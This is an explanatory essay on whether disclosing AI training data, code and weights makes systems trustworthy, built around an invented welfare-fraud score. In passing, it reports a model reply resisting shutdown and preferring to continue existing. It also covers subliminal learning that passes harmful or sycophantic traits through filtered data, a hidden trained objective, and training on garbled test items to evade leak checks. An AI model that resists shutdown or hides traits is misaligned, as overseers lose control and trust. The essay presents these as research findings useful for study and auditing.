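# Disclosing AI Training Data and Algorithms to Third Parties: Does It Make Systems More Trustworthy?

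## What is disclosed, to whom, and what would make an AI system trustworthy?

In AI governance, disclosure means giving people outside an organisation access to an AI system or to information the organisation holds about it. Disclosure may cover the training data, the code, the trained model, or records of the system's use. The recipients are third parties, who neither built the system nor run it. They include regulators, auditors, researchers, journalists, courts, and the people the system helps to make decisions about.

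The case for disclosure usually rests on trust. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a review of 84 AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. The European Commission's expert group on AI made it one of seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". California and the European Union have since written disclosure of training data into law, though *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds gaps between what such laws require and what is needed to achieve their aims. All of this assumes that letting outsiders examine a system makes it more trustworthy, or at least gives people better reason to trust it.

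### A welfare-fraud score

Suppose a city that pays welfare benefits buys a product from a software vendor to catch false claims. For each claimant, the product reads the application, the payment history and the caseworkers' notes, and returns a fraud score between 0 and 100. Claims that score above 80 go to an investigator, who can suspend payment during the inquiry. The product uses a large language model that the vendor rents from another company, the model provider, and has adapted with a few thousand old fraud cases from other cities. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product to make decisions about people.

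Each of the three holds something the others lack. The provider has the original training data, the training code and the model itself. The vendor has the old fraud cases and the software that turns the model's output into a score. The city has its claimants' files, a log of past scores and the results of its investigations.

Four outsiders want different information about the system. A resident whose payments have stopped wants to know why the claim scored 91 and which entry in the file to contest. A journalist wants to know whether high scores cluster in certain districts, which requires thousands of cases rather than one. An auditor hired by the city council wants to run invented claims through the product and look inside it when a result seems odd. A regulator wants to know whether the companies had any right to the data and who is responsible for a wrongly suspended payment.

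A document that satisfied the regulator could leave the resident as puzzled as before. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions of transparency, each from a different perspective, and complain that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result. They sort the literature by whether it concerns a system's data, the system itself or its outputs. The resident is asking about an output and the regulator mostly about data, while the auditor will eventually want information on all three.

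### What "the algorithm" may mean

People who want disclosure often ask for "the algorithm", and the word is less definite than it sounds. To see why, take a fraud model far simpler than the vendor's, with only two inputs:

score = *w*₁ × (missed appointments) + *w*₂ × (changes of address)

The numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. At the start of training they have arbitrary values. The training code takes an old case, computes the score, and compares it with what investigators actually found. For each weight it then works out how the error would change if the weight rose a little (this rate of change is the gradient) and moves the weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

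new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Then it goes on to the next case. After many rounds the weights settle, say at 11 and 2. These numbers result from running the training code on the data, and neither appears in the code or in any case file. The same code would run just as well on data about crop yields. A large language model learns by the same loop, but it has billions of weights and first learns to predict the next piece of text. To adapt the model to fraud cases, the vendor restarts the loop with new examples.

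"The algorithm" may therefore mean the training procedure, the trained model, or the city's whole decision procedure. The trained model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses the weights. The decision procedure also includes the vendor's instructions to the model and the threshold of 80. If the city lowered the threshold to 60, many more residents would face an investigator, even though the model would not have changed. Larsson and Heintz point out that computer scientists use "algorithm" narrowly, for a finite step-by-step way of solving a class of problems, while writers on governance use it for nearly everything around the system. They mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that listed algorithms as one of seven things to address, along with data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

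### Levels of data disclosure

Data disclosure also comes in degrees. Shen and colleagues distinguish documents about the data (their level 1) from access to the data (level 2), and subdivide each. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the vendor's fraud cases.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What it could settle in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset documentation | Size, sources and cleaning steps; whether the data include personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | Whether the cases contain personal data at all |
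| 1b. Supply-chain documentation | Who collected and labelled the data, under what consent, licence and contract, and for what pay | Whether the other cities had agreed to pass on their cases |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given item is in the data | Whether a resident's own file from a previous city is among the cases |
| 2b. Subset access | Some of the data, or a sample | Given a large enough random sample, how closely the cases resemble this city's claimants |
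| 2c. Full access | All the data for one or more stages of training, validation and testing, including later additions | The same, with the rare cases that a sample would miss |

The levels are only partly cumulative. Full access includes dataset information, membership answers and samples, but not information about the supply chain. Someone could hold a copy of every fraud case and still not know whether the people in them had consented or what the labellers were paid. Membership access is also complicated because "in the data" is a fuzzy notion. A long and unusual letter is either there or not, but a stock phrase such as "failed to attend" will turn up no matter who wrote it, and whether a paraphrase of the letter counts depends on how the system matches text.

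Shen and colleagues work out the least disclosure that would serve each purpose, which is what matters for policy. A buyer who wants to avoid products built on personal data needs only dataset documentation. A person who wants to know whether a model learned from their name and likeness needs membership access, and an auditor who wants to judge how representative the data are needs a subset or the whole. The city's case is more complicated because its product has two sets of training data. The vendor might disclose all its fraud cases while the provider published a page of generalities about the rest.

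### Levels of model access

An outsider can also examine the model without seeing any of its training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit claims to the product and read the scores. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it could have produced. With white-box access, the auditor can see everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a file) and the gradients, and can also train the model further to see what that reveals. With what the paper calls "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

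Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat these levels as cumulative, so anyone with white-box access also has the other two. Like Casper and colleagues, they put source code, training data, documentation and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A person can have this access without seeing any of the model's internals, or have all the weights and still lack it.

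Other writers define these terms differently, so a promise of "white-box access" is hard to interpret unless it specifies what is included. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include the training data as well. They define grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, instructions and stored documents but not the model's weights, so a vendor could have grey-box access by their definition and only black-box access by Casper's. The narrow sense of "white-box", access to weights and internal activity, is more useful here because it separates questions about the model from questions about the data.

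Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case close to the city's. A financial firm deploys another company's AI assistant, and over some weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can go through its logs and replay conversations, but cannot inspect the model. The model provider can check whether someone planted bad examples in the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful advice and has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with less confidence. They add that real access is usually patchier, and that an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions the model was following.

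How much an auditor can learn also depends on time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information about the model and the length of the examination as three separate quantities. An auditor who has all of a model's weights for two days may learn less than one who has black-box access for a month.

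### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust because it reliably does what people rely on it to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms relative to a "contract", an explicit or tacit expectation about how the system will behave. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

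So no one can judge whether the fraud score is trustworthy until someone states the contract. The score might satisfy a contract requiring that high-scoring claims be false more often than low-scoring ones, yet violate one requiring that honest claimants with irregular incomes score no higher than other honest claimants. The definition of trust fits the resident awkwardly, because nobody asked whether the resident accepted the vulnerability. It fits the council and the caseworkers better, because they can choose whether to rely on the score.

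Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, which means the trust would fall if someone made the system worse at keeping the contract. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because both cost money, but making the model's predictions worse would change neither the interface nor the user's trust. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. An experimenter can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly degrading or improving the model, and measuring it again.

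Trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. In what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, a person understands how the model actually reasons and finds that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust rests on outward signs, such as test results, past performance or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model, and it is warranted only if those signs are reliable. Most residents will only ever have extrinsic trust.

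The definition also keeps the question from being trivial. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, lists transparency among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with validity, safety, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. If transparency is part of what "trustworthy" means, disclosure makes a system more trustworthy by definition. But NIST also acknowledges that a transparent system need not be accurate, secure or fair, and claims only that these qualities are hard to establish in an opaque one. That claim is about evidence and could be false. It is more interesting than the definitional claim because publishing the vendor's code and the provider's weights would not by itself change any resident's score.

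### From disclosure to warranted trust

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company guards its trade secrets or a city hides its criteria so that claimants cannot game them. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale of machine learning, because even an expert with full access cannot trace billions of weights to a reason that a person would recognise. Disclosure directly removes only the secrecy. It may help indirectly with the other two if someone with the skill explains the material to those without it, or if researchers use open weights to build better tools for studying models.

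The argument for disclosure thus needs several further steps, and its proponents do give them. According to tcworld, a trade magazine for technical writers, the European expert group's guidelines want developers to document data sets, labelling and algorithms so that people can identify why a decision was wrong, which could in turn help to prevent future mistakes. Written out in full, the claim is a chain:

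disclosure → understanding → detection of faults → correction → warranted trust

In the city's case, the vendor would hand over its old fraud cases and let the auditor examine the adapted model. The auditor would learn that missed appointments weigh heavily in the score because investigators elsewhere had treated them as a sign of fraud. Tests would then show that honest claimants with chronic illnesses often score above 80. The vendor would retrain the model, and the city would reopen the suspended claims. The council would then rely on the score because the fault was gone, and would stop relying on it if the fault came back.

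Each of the four arrows can fail even when the ones before it hold. The auditor may read all the cases and understand nothing useful, or find the fault and have no power to make anyone fix it. If each arrow held 80% of the time when the previous one had held, disclosure would lead to warranted trust only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). It also matters who does the work at each step. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would rather give vetted auditors deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

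There are also shortcuts, some better than others. The journalist might detect a bias from the scores alone, without knowing its cause. The vendor might clean up its data before publication for fear of criticism, so that the problem is corrected before anyone outside can detect it. Or residents might trust the score more simply because the code is on a public website, even if nobody has read it. That last kind of trust is unwarranted by the test of Jacovi and colleagues. But if the auditor finds a fault that nobody can fix and the city drops the product, disclosure has still worked, even though the result is warranted distrust.

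## Does seeing the training data and code explain what a model does?

There is a good case that the training data and code do explain what a model does. The same training code can produce a fraud model or a model of crop yields, so most of what is particular to a finished model comes from its data. If the vendor's product treats missed appointments as a sign of fraud, it learned to do so from old cases. An outsider who could read those cases might trace a resident's score of 91 back to the ones that produced it. They might notice that the cases include hardly anyone with a chronic illness, and doubt those claimants' scores before anyone complained. They could also check the vendor's accuracy figures. If 200 of the 500 cases in the vendor's test also appear in the training data, the product may have memorised the answers. Auditors have used a searchable training set to uncover a hidden objective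 that researchers had trained into a model.

Searching training data for gaps and leaked test cases takes patience and a good search tool, but tracing an output to its sources is harder. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to a given output.

### Leaving one example out

The simplest way to measure a training example's contribution to a prediction is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution. Suppose a model always predicts the mean of its training values. Trained on 10, 10, 10 and 50, it predicts 20. Without the 50 it predicts 10, so the 50 raised the prediction by 10. Without one of the 10s it predicts 23.3, so each 10 lowered the prediction by 3.3.

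Measuring a document's influence on a language model by retraining without it requires a whole new training run for each document, and a training set may hold billions. The results can also mislead when documents repeat each other. If forty articles give Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, a model retrained without one of them will still answer correctly. Each article then scores close to zero, although the model learned the fact from the forty articles together.

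### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, avoid the retraining. Instead of deleting an example, one works out how the trained model would shift if that example counted very slightly more in training:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the list of all the trained weights, and *z* is the training example. *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss, the size of the model's error on *z*, and ∇*L* is its gradient. The output to be explained, such as a fraud score, is *f*, and ∇*f* gives the rate at which it changes with each weight. The ᵀ turns ∇*f* from a column into a row, so that the multiplication yields a single number. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, *z* can shift the weights only a little, because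 moving them far would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this. Multiplying the influence by −1/*N* estimates the effect of removing one of *N* examples.

In the toy model, *θ* is the prediction itself, 20, and a suitable loss is ½(*θ* − *z*)². The gradient for the value 50 is 20 − 50 = −30, and *H* and ∇*f* are both 1. The influence of the 50 is therefore 30, and removing it should change the prediction by −30/4 = −7.5, to 12.5, but the true answer is 10. The formula is a linear approximation around the current model, and removing a quarter of the data is too large a change for it to be accurate. With a million values instead of four, the error would be negligible.

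Large models bring worse problems. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so at that size it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. They approximated it in blocks, treating the model's layers as independent of each other. The formula also assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, but a large model has many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *H* may then have no inverse. Replacing it with a matrix that can be inverted makes the calculation possible, but the result answers a narrower question about how the model would change if training emphasized the example more while the model's weights and outputs had to stay close to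 their current values. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against that narrower question and left open how well the answers match the effects of actual retraining.

Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and said it would rather continue existing. In a model with 810 million weights, the training passages with the most influence on this reply merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. They read this as evidence that such replies imitate stories and do not come from sophisticated planning. They also found that influence usually spreads over many passages, which makes it hard to give the resident a short list of the cases behind a score.

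### How accurate the estimates are

Newer methods better estimate how a model would have behaved without some of its training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) takes the gradient through every step of training instead of working from the finished model, and by standard measures it predicts the effect of removing data almost exactly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation takes about as much computation as training the model, and one calculation covers every possible set of deletions for a given output. An outsider would need the training data, the training code, and computing power close to the developer's.

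Long training runs remain difficult. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation overflowed on the full training of a model with only 86 million weights. After a repair, its predictions barely correlated with the results of real retraining, at 0.17 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over stretches of 100 training steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty: errors grow with the size of each training step and the number of steps still to come. Many methods also assume the simple weight update of the fraud example, but most developers use AdamW, a rule that also draws on a running record of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with true results for a Llama model of about a billion weights from 0.33 to 0.67 in the most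 favourable setting and from 0.16 to 0.28 in the least favourable.

Attribution methods can also fail when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so that they knew which documents each fact had come from. When one document stated each fact, a widely used method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When fifty documents stated it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. A plain keyword search did well throughout. Yu and colleagues attributed the failure to averaging over all the words in a document, which dilutes the signal from the few that carry the fact. When they scored only the most influential words and also changed the loss, the share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. That is a large improvement, but the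 test used single-word answers and facts that keywords could easily identify.

The "source" of a model's answer can mean a passage that states the fact or a passage that changes the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran attribution for a model with 8 billion weights over more than 160 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, and attribution was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. Some passages that change the answer never mention the fact and only strengthen patterns the model has learned about names or about what kind of answer usually follows. The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models grew. A journalist checking whether a claim is true needs passages that state the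 fact, while an auditor who wants to know why the model made the claim needs passages that changed its answer.

Perhaps the fairest test of attribution is whether it helps anyone change a model. Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language, in an experiment that Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examine in detail in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Deleting the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by a tenth at most. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by a third and damaged the model's general command of language. Common function words and stray odd tokens had inflated many of the influence scores. After the experimenters corrected for these and suppressed only small clusters of toxic words during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The first ranking was of whole documents,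 which were the wrong unit, and the experimenters found the mistake only when they tried to act on the ranking.

### OLMoTrace

A much simpler approach looks for matching text instead of causes. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest runs of words in a model's answer that also occur verbatim in the data. Scanning all the data for each answer would take far too long, so the developers sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows, which lets the tool find a match by checking only a few positions. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by their overlap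 with the conversation. The process takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, and for web documents it often leads to the original page. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle dated from the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open the matching page and judge whether to believe it. When the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the data from the last stage of training. Neither match shows that the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that page because it had learned the content from other pages that worded it differently. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as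 evidence for it.

The lack of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool worked on very short snippets, but in snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into fragments that many documents share, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first.

### What the code leaves out

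Code helps less than data with questions about a model's behaviour, because it doesn't contain the learned weights. Larsson and Heintz conclude that when a system treats people unfairly, the cause usually lies in the relation between data and algorithm, and that a review of the code is very unlikely to find it. The vendor's code would answer narrower questions, such as whether the product reads a claimant's postcode, which cases the vendor filtered out before training, and how a model's answer becomes a number between 0 and 100. Someone with the code, the data and enough computing power could also repeat the training. OPEN-1B, a training run designed for outside auditing, is meant to allow this. They would still have to find out what the resulting copy of the model does.

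### Text that was never in the data

A language model can complete a passage word for word even if its training data contained no exact copy of that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce exactly when given the first. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, they found about 152,000 such passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the passages from the data and trained new models, which could still complete up to 40% of them. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

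For every surviving passage the researchers looked up, they found near-copies in the data, differing by perhaps a word or a punctuation mark. As the deletion became stricter, the surviving passages increasingly consisted of predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A yes-or-no answer about whether a passage was in the training data can therefore be correct but misleading.

The second half of the study is more relevant to catching leaked test questions. The experimenters took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including a newspaper article and a company's blog post, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some versions they replaced as many as half the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. After brief training on the garbled versions, models could often recite the original, and larger models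 did so more readily. Developers usually check for leaks by searching for shared runs of text. OpenAI looked for 50 shared characters when it tested GPT-4, and Meta looked for eight shared tokens with Llama 3. A dishonest developer could train on garbled test questions and pass such a check. A person would recognise the text with random capitals at once, but no one reads billions of documents, and the search tools used instead look for exact matches.

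### Traits that leave no visible sign

Someone who knows where to look can see the evidence in near-copies, but subliminal learning is harder to detect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful dispositions also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

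Gisler and colleagues extended the result to ordinary prose. Their teacher paraphrased sentences about software or microscopes, and a second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral one. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18 points. It was 11 points for eagles, about 2 or 3 for wolves and elephants, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for owls. A person could read all 10,000 training examples without recognising any sign of a fondness for dolphins.

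Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, and in 13% when the test used none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from OLMo to Qwen, a model from a different family. This evidence suggests that the channel is unreliable and works mainly between closely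 related models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to the GPT-4.1 nano models that Gisler and colleagues used.

A related effect does cross between model families, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. The experimenters scored each pair by how much more strongly a model favoured the "better" answer when told to be extremely sycophantic, and kept only the highest-scoring pairs. They wrote no new text, but training on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic, including models unrelated to the one used for scoring.

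Other kinds of disclosure can help where reading the data fails. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly, so a line of supply-chain documentation could reveal more than the full text of the data. Access to weights can also help. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had one teacher model produce data for several unrelated tasks, trained the same base model on each set, and compared the changes in the weights. The changes that served a task varied between tasks, but those that carried the hidden trait were nearly the same each time. When the researchers isolated and amplified the shared change, the model brought up the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations. They did not have to know beforehand what to look for. However, the method always returns some candidate,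 and someone still has to judge whether it is a trait.

### Representative data and fair results

One of the most common reasons for wanting to see training data is to check whether they represent the people a system will judge. This check does not settle whether the system is fair, because representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment. In the toy model, suppose that the correct value is 10 for nine claimants in ten and 50 for the tenth. A perfectly representative sample of 100 claimants has a mean of 14, so the model is wrong by 4 for the majority and by 36 for the minority. A sample with equal numbers from each group has a mean of 30, so the model is wrong by 20 for everyone. The unrepresentative sample makes the errors equal, but the average error is larger. If the model were given each claimant's group, it could learn both correct values from either sample.

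The recorded outcomes can also be skewed. If investigators in other cities looked harder at tenants than at homeowners, they will have found more fraud among tenants, and the model will learn that pattern even if the sample mirrors the population exactly. Reading the cases can still reveal that a group is missing altogether and that the model has therefore learned very little about it. To find other problems, the auditor has to compare the product's errors across groups.

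### Why the data are there

An outsider also cannot tell from a dataset what its makers left out, or why. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Orr argues that a dataset's contents reveal little about why they were included. The large AI companies run their own web crawlers, programs that collect pages by following links, and nobody outside knows how these choose which pages to fetch first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that dataset documentation tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy account written afterwards, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

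This argument has limited force as a point about explaining a model, because training on the same text would produce the same weights whatever the reasons for choosing it. The argument is stronger for anyone who wants to contest a decision or predict a gap. If the vendor took its fraud cases from whichever cities answered its emails, the auditor has reason to ask about the other cities, whose cases won't appear in the training data. The preference-data experiment gives another reason to ask how data was selected, because the selection rule was what changed the model in that experiment.

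### Seeing and knowing

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argued more generally that seeing inside a system is not the same as knowing it. Larsson and Heintz connect this argument to an old metaphor: people say they "see" something when they understand it, so calling a system "transparent" makes it sound like one that people understand. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold systems to account by looking across them, at the people and institutions the technology connects, than by looking inside. In the city, a complete account of the weights would leave out other things that help determine what the system does to people: the threshold of 80, the caseworker who stops reading once the score exceeds it, and the backlog that keeps a resident's payments suspended for months.

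Partial knowledge can still be very useful to someone equipped to use it, and Larsson and Heintz themselves report a call for a "critical audience". The toxicity experiment supports this. The researchers had only a partial explanation of the model, but it was enough to make the model much less toxic. Partial knowledge is easy to overstate, though. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five claims that people tend to confuse, and the table applies them to an auditor who suspects the cases about missed appointments.

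| The auditor's claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These old cases contributed to the high scores | Attribution estimates for a stated output and a stated change to the data | Whether such cases would be useful in future training |
| They did so because they mention missed appointments | A reading of the cases that also considers rival explanations, such as shared wording | Whether the model really relies on that pattern |
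| The pattern predicts scores for other claimants | Predictions checked on claims that played no part in making them | What a change to the data would do |
| Removing the cases corrects the fault | A retrained product, compared with the old one on everything it does | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the remedy works elsewhere |
| The auditor knows how the cases shaped the model's workings | A separately tested account that links data, internal activity and behaviour | Which data the vendor should use next |

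With the vendor's cases and enough skill, the auditor can make some progress on the first three claims. The fourth requires retraining the product, which the auditor can do only with the model and its training code, or with the vendor's help. The fourth doesn't depend on the fifth, so the vendor could correct the scores before anyone understood how the model works. The resident would then have a better score but still wouldn't know for certain why the first one was 91.

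## Does disclosure make people trust a system, and do they trust the right ones?

The city might publish the data or code behind its fraud score because it wants residents and caseworkers to trust the score. Whether the score deserves their trust is a separate question. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from that year's Reith Lectures on BBC radio, that public debate had confused trust with trustworthiness.

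O'Neill argues that people need trust only where they lack proof, so some trust will always go to the wrong people. The aim should be to trust those who deserve it and no one else. To do that, people need to be able to trace a claim to its source, question the source, and see whether the claim holds up. More information doesn't help if nobody can check it. The city could publish every weight in the fraud model, and the resident would still have nothing to check. But if it announced that investigators had cleared 300 of the 1,000 claimants whose payments it suspended last year, a journalist could compare that figure with the records of appeals.

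O'Neill adds that deception, not secrecy, undermines trust. Disclosure ends secrecy, but deceivers can publish too. Disclosure can even make people less candid, because they may write blandly when they know the public will read it. A vendor required to document its fraud cases could write only true sentences and still tell readers nothing useful.

A less secure part of O'Neill's argument is the observation that trust seems to have fallen in the years when transparency increased. This doesn't show that openness lowers trust, because many other things changed in those years, and O'Neill also gives good reasons to doubt that trust fell at all. The evidence comes from polls, and people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. The observation is a fair reply to anyone who promised that openness would improve the polls. The claim about checkable information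 doesn't depend on it.

### Access and explanation

Disclosure might give people access to an algorithm or an explanation of its decision, and experiments on algorithms in government test the two separately. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave people one of two invented scenarios. In one, an automated system refused a visa, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, which is close to the city's case, a system raised a suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more discretion. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the extra trust also went to the human official who made the decision. However, the effects differed between the scenarios. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to build citizens' trust.

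*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanation again raised trust, but access also mattered, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the outcome as "mixed". *Why did I receive a parking fine?* (Zijlstra, 2023), a master's thesis on parking fines in Rotterdam, also found that both access and explanation raised trust in the institution. Explanation therefore has the better record, but these results don't justify concluding that access does nothing for trust.

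Both the original study and the replication draw on the theory of procedural fairness, the idea that people judge an authority partly by how it treats them while making a decision. If the theory is right, an explanation can win trust because it is courteous. That may be a good reason for the city to explain its decisions. But the city can explain an inaccurate score as courteously as an accurate one, and people reading a scenario cannot find out whether the score is accurate.

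### Promising information about the training data

An older experiment tested disclosure of training data directly. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) wrote 128 versions of a scenario in which an AI model made or helped to make a decision about either the length of a prison sentence or a customer's meal plan. In half of the versions, participants read that information would be available about the source and amount of the training data, the amount of test data, and the model's accuracy. In the other half, they read that it would not be. The 320 participants, recruited online, each rated two scenarios. The promise of information raised their trust ratings, as did a statement that people could examine the model and understand its decisions.

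The participants never saw any of the information, so they did not know whether the data were good or whether the model was right 95% of the time or 55%. They knew only that someone would be able to find out. Their reaction is defensible when disclosure is voluntary, because a developer with something to hide has more reason to keep quiet, so willingness to disclose is some evidence of quality. Once a law requires every vendor to describe its training data, the promise to disclose is no longer evidence of quality, because good and bad vendors will all make it.

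The trustworthiness scale also has a flaw. One of its four items was about whether the decision maker needed more information about how the model had been trained and tested, and agreeing lowered the trust score. People who had just read that no such information would be available had an obvious reason to agree, so part of the effect on that scale may come from the item's wording. Ashoori and Weisz also measured reliability, technical competence and liking on separate scales that do not include that item. They asked, too, whether trust in AI is always desirable.

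Later work suggests why a promise can be enough. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it, even if they never opened the explanation. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. This false sense of understanding could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. If the same happens in the city, a link to the fraud model's code could reassure residents who never click it.

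### Does the content of an explanation matter?

If explanations worked by giving people reasons, a better reason should produce more trust. A system used by the Dutch police offered a chance to test this. It assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version and tried it on representative samples of citizens. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants received an explanation of the procedure, some the rationale for the recommendation, and others both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. In the second, with 1,005 people, the researchers added instructions on how to get the outcome the person wanted. *Trust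 in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of the work, describes the effect of these instructions as "limited but real".

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. Trust based on that effort would be as unwarranted as trust based on a polished interface, because the vendor could make the fraud model worse while putting just as much effort into explaining it.

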